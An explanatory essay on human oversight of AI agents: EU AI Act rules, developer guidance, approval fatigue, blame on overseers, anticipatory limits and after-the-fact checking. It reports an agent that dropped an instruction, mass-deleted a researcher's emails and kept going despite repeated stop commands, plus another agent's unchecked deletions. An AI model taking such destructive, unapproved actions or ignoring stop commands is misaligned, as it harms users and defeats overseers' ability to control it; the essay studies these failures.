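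This duty requires that people be able to intervene, but for most systems it doesn't require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

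Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services.

The Act doesn't define an "agent", and Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the work it does. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent like PocketOS's normally isn't, so Article 14 would not have required anyone to be able to stop it. Huang criticises Article 14 for not specifying whether people must oversee each operation or the outcome of the whole task.

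### What developers tell their models

Some developers also instruct their models to be careful. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the model should behave, asks for special caution about destructive actions. It says the moment before such an action is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tell models to limit side effects and take care before costly or irreversible actions, for example by backing up files before overwriting them.

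This advice is sensible and probably prevents many accidents that no one hears about. But it works only if the model recognises that an action is irreversible, and PocketOS's agent had not checked what it was deleting. The instruction also has to stay in the model's context. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who asked an agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she shut down the program.

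If the agent's email password had not allowed deletion, losing the instruction would have done no harm. In discussing security, Nannini and colleagues likewise argue that limits on what an agent may do belong outside the model.

### When approval becomes a habit

If 1 in 10,000 actions is seriously wrong, a person who approves 200 a day will see a bad one about every 50 working days. They are unlikely to stay alert. If their chance of catching a bad action fell from 60 to 10 per cent, the value of the check in the earlier example would fall from $3 to 50 cents per action.

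*When Agents Act Unwatched* warns about this fatigue but doesn't measure it. Some evidence comes from medicine, where Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so the doctors were often right to override them, but a doctor used to dismissing bad alerts may also dismiss a good one.

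A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because nearly all the requests may deserve approval. A company can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a request it knows to be bad. Airports do this with baggage scanners, which sometimes show staff an image of a weapon that isn't there.

The best remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people for permission less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its coding agent to a sandbox had cut permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's own use. The agent could work freely inside the sandbox, so people only had to decide whether to allow actions that reached outside it.

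### Overseers who take the blame

Even an alert overseer may be unable to help. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described people who are blamed for the failures of automated systems they had little control over. She compared them to the part of a car designed to crumple in a crash, except that the person absorbs the damage and the technology's reputation survives.

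The Tempe crash partly fits her description. Vasquez deserved some blame for not watching the road, but Uber had designed the software and put her in the car alone, and only she faced charges.

A company can easily create the same arrangement by adding an "approve" button and holding whoever pressed it responsible. Before accepting that approval shifted responsibility to that person, a reviewer should ask whether they had enough information, time and authority to refuse. If refusing would have got them into trouble for slowing the work, the company made much of the decision for them.

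### Setting the limits in advance

Constant approval also removes much of the benefit of an agent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical paper, gives the example of a secretary agent that answers email and arranges meetings for the head of a research group. The agent handles dozens of items an hour. If she has to approve each one, she may as well do the work herself.

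Checking each action on its own could also miss the problem. The agent might reasonably decline a student's request for a meeting because the slot is taken. By the end of the week, most of the people it has turned down may be students, since they tend to ask at short notice. The person it works for thinks supervising students is one of her main duties and would never have agreed to that pattern.

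Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, stating what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must consult her. For example, she might require approval before any unpublished manuscript leaves the group, and a warning after the agent declines three students in a week. After each period of work, she reviews the pattern of actions and revises the agenda.

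They call this anticipatory oversight and present it as an addition to live intervention and later review. It directs the overseer's attention to where it is most useful. It also partly answers Elish's objection, because the overseer has to account for the limits she chose, not for a message she had no chance to see. On their view, she must give an account even if she did nothing wrong, but she deserves blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. If she set reasonable limits and the system failed to follow them, the provider must answer for the failure.

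The proposal has a weakness when harm is irreversible. She may not realize that she cares about the pattern of declined meetings until several students have gone without supervision. Later versions of the agenda benefit from that experience, but the first version has to prevent any harm she couldn't bear to learn from after the fact.

Writing limits down also doesn't enforce them, so Baum and colleagues call for technical barriers as well as training. They admit that agendas and inspection records could become a show of control that changes nothing. If a high-risk agent needs this kind of oversight and current technology can't provide it, they say, people should wait to deploy it. But they offer no experiment showing that people can write good agendas, and they leave out cases where several people or organisations share control.

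### Where checking afterwards is better

For many everyday tasks, checking first costs more than it saves. If rollback reliably recovers 95 per cent of the loss in the earlier example, approving 10,000 actions at $1 each costs $10,000 but prevents an average loss of only $1,500. The company would do better to spend the money on backups and on automatic tests of the results.

A reviewer can often judge a finished result more easily than a command, as GoEX argues. Checking afterwards also lets the agent finish without waiting and directs people's attention to work they can see. These are good reasons to let an agent edit a spreadsheet or reorganise a copy of some files before anyone checks the work.

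Reviewing an action afterward is no longer enough once other people start relying on the result. An editor can let an agent rewrite a brochure, compare the versions later and restore any paragraph she prefers, but she should read the brochure before the agent sends it to the printer.
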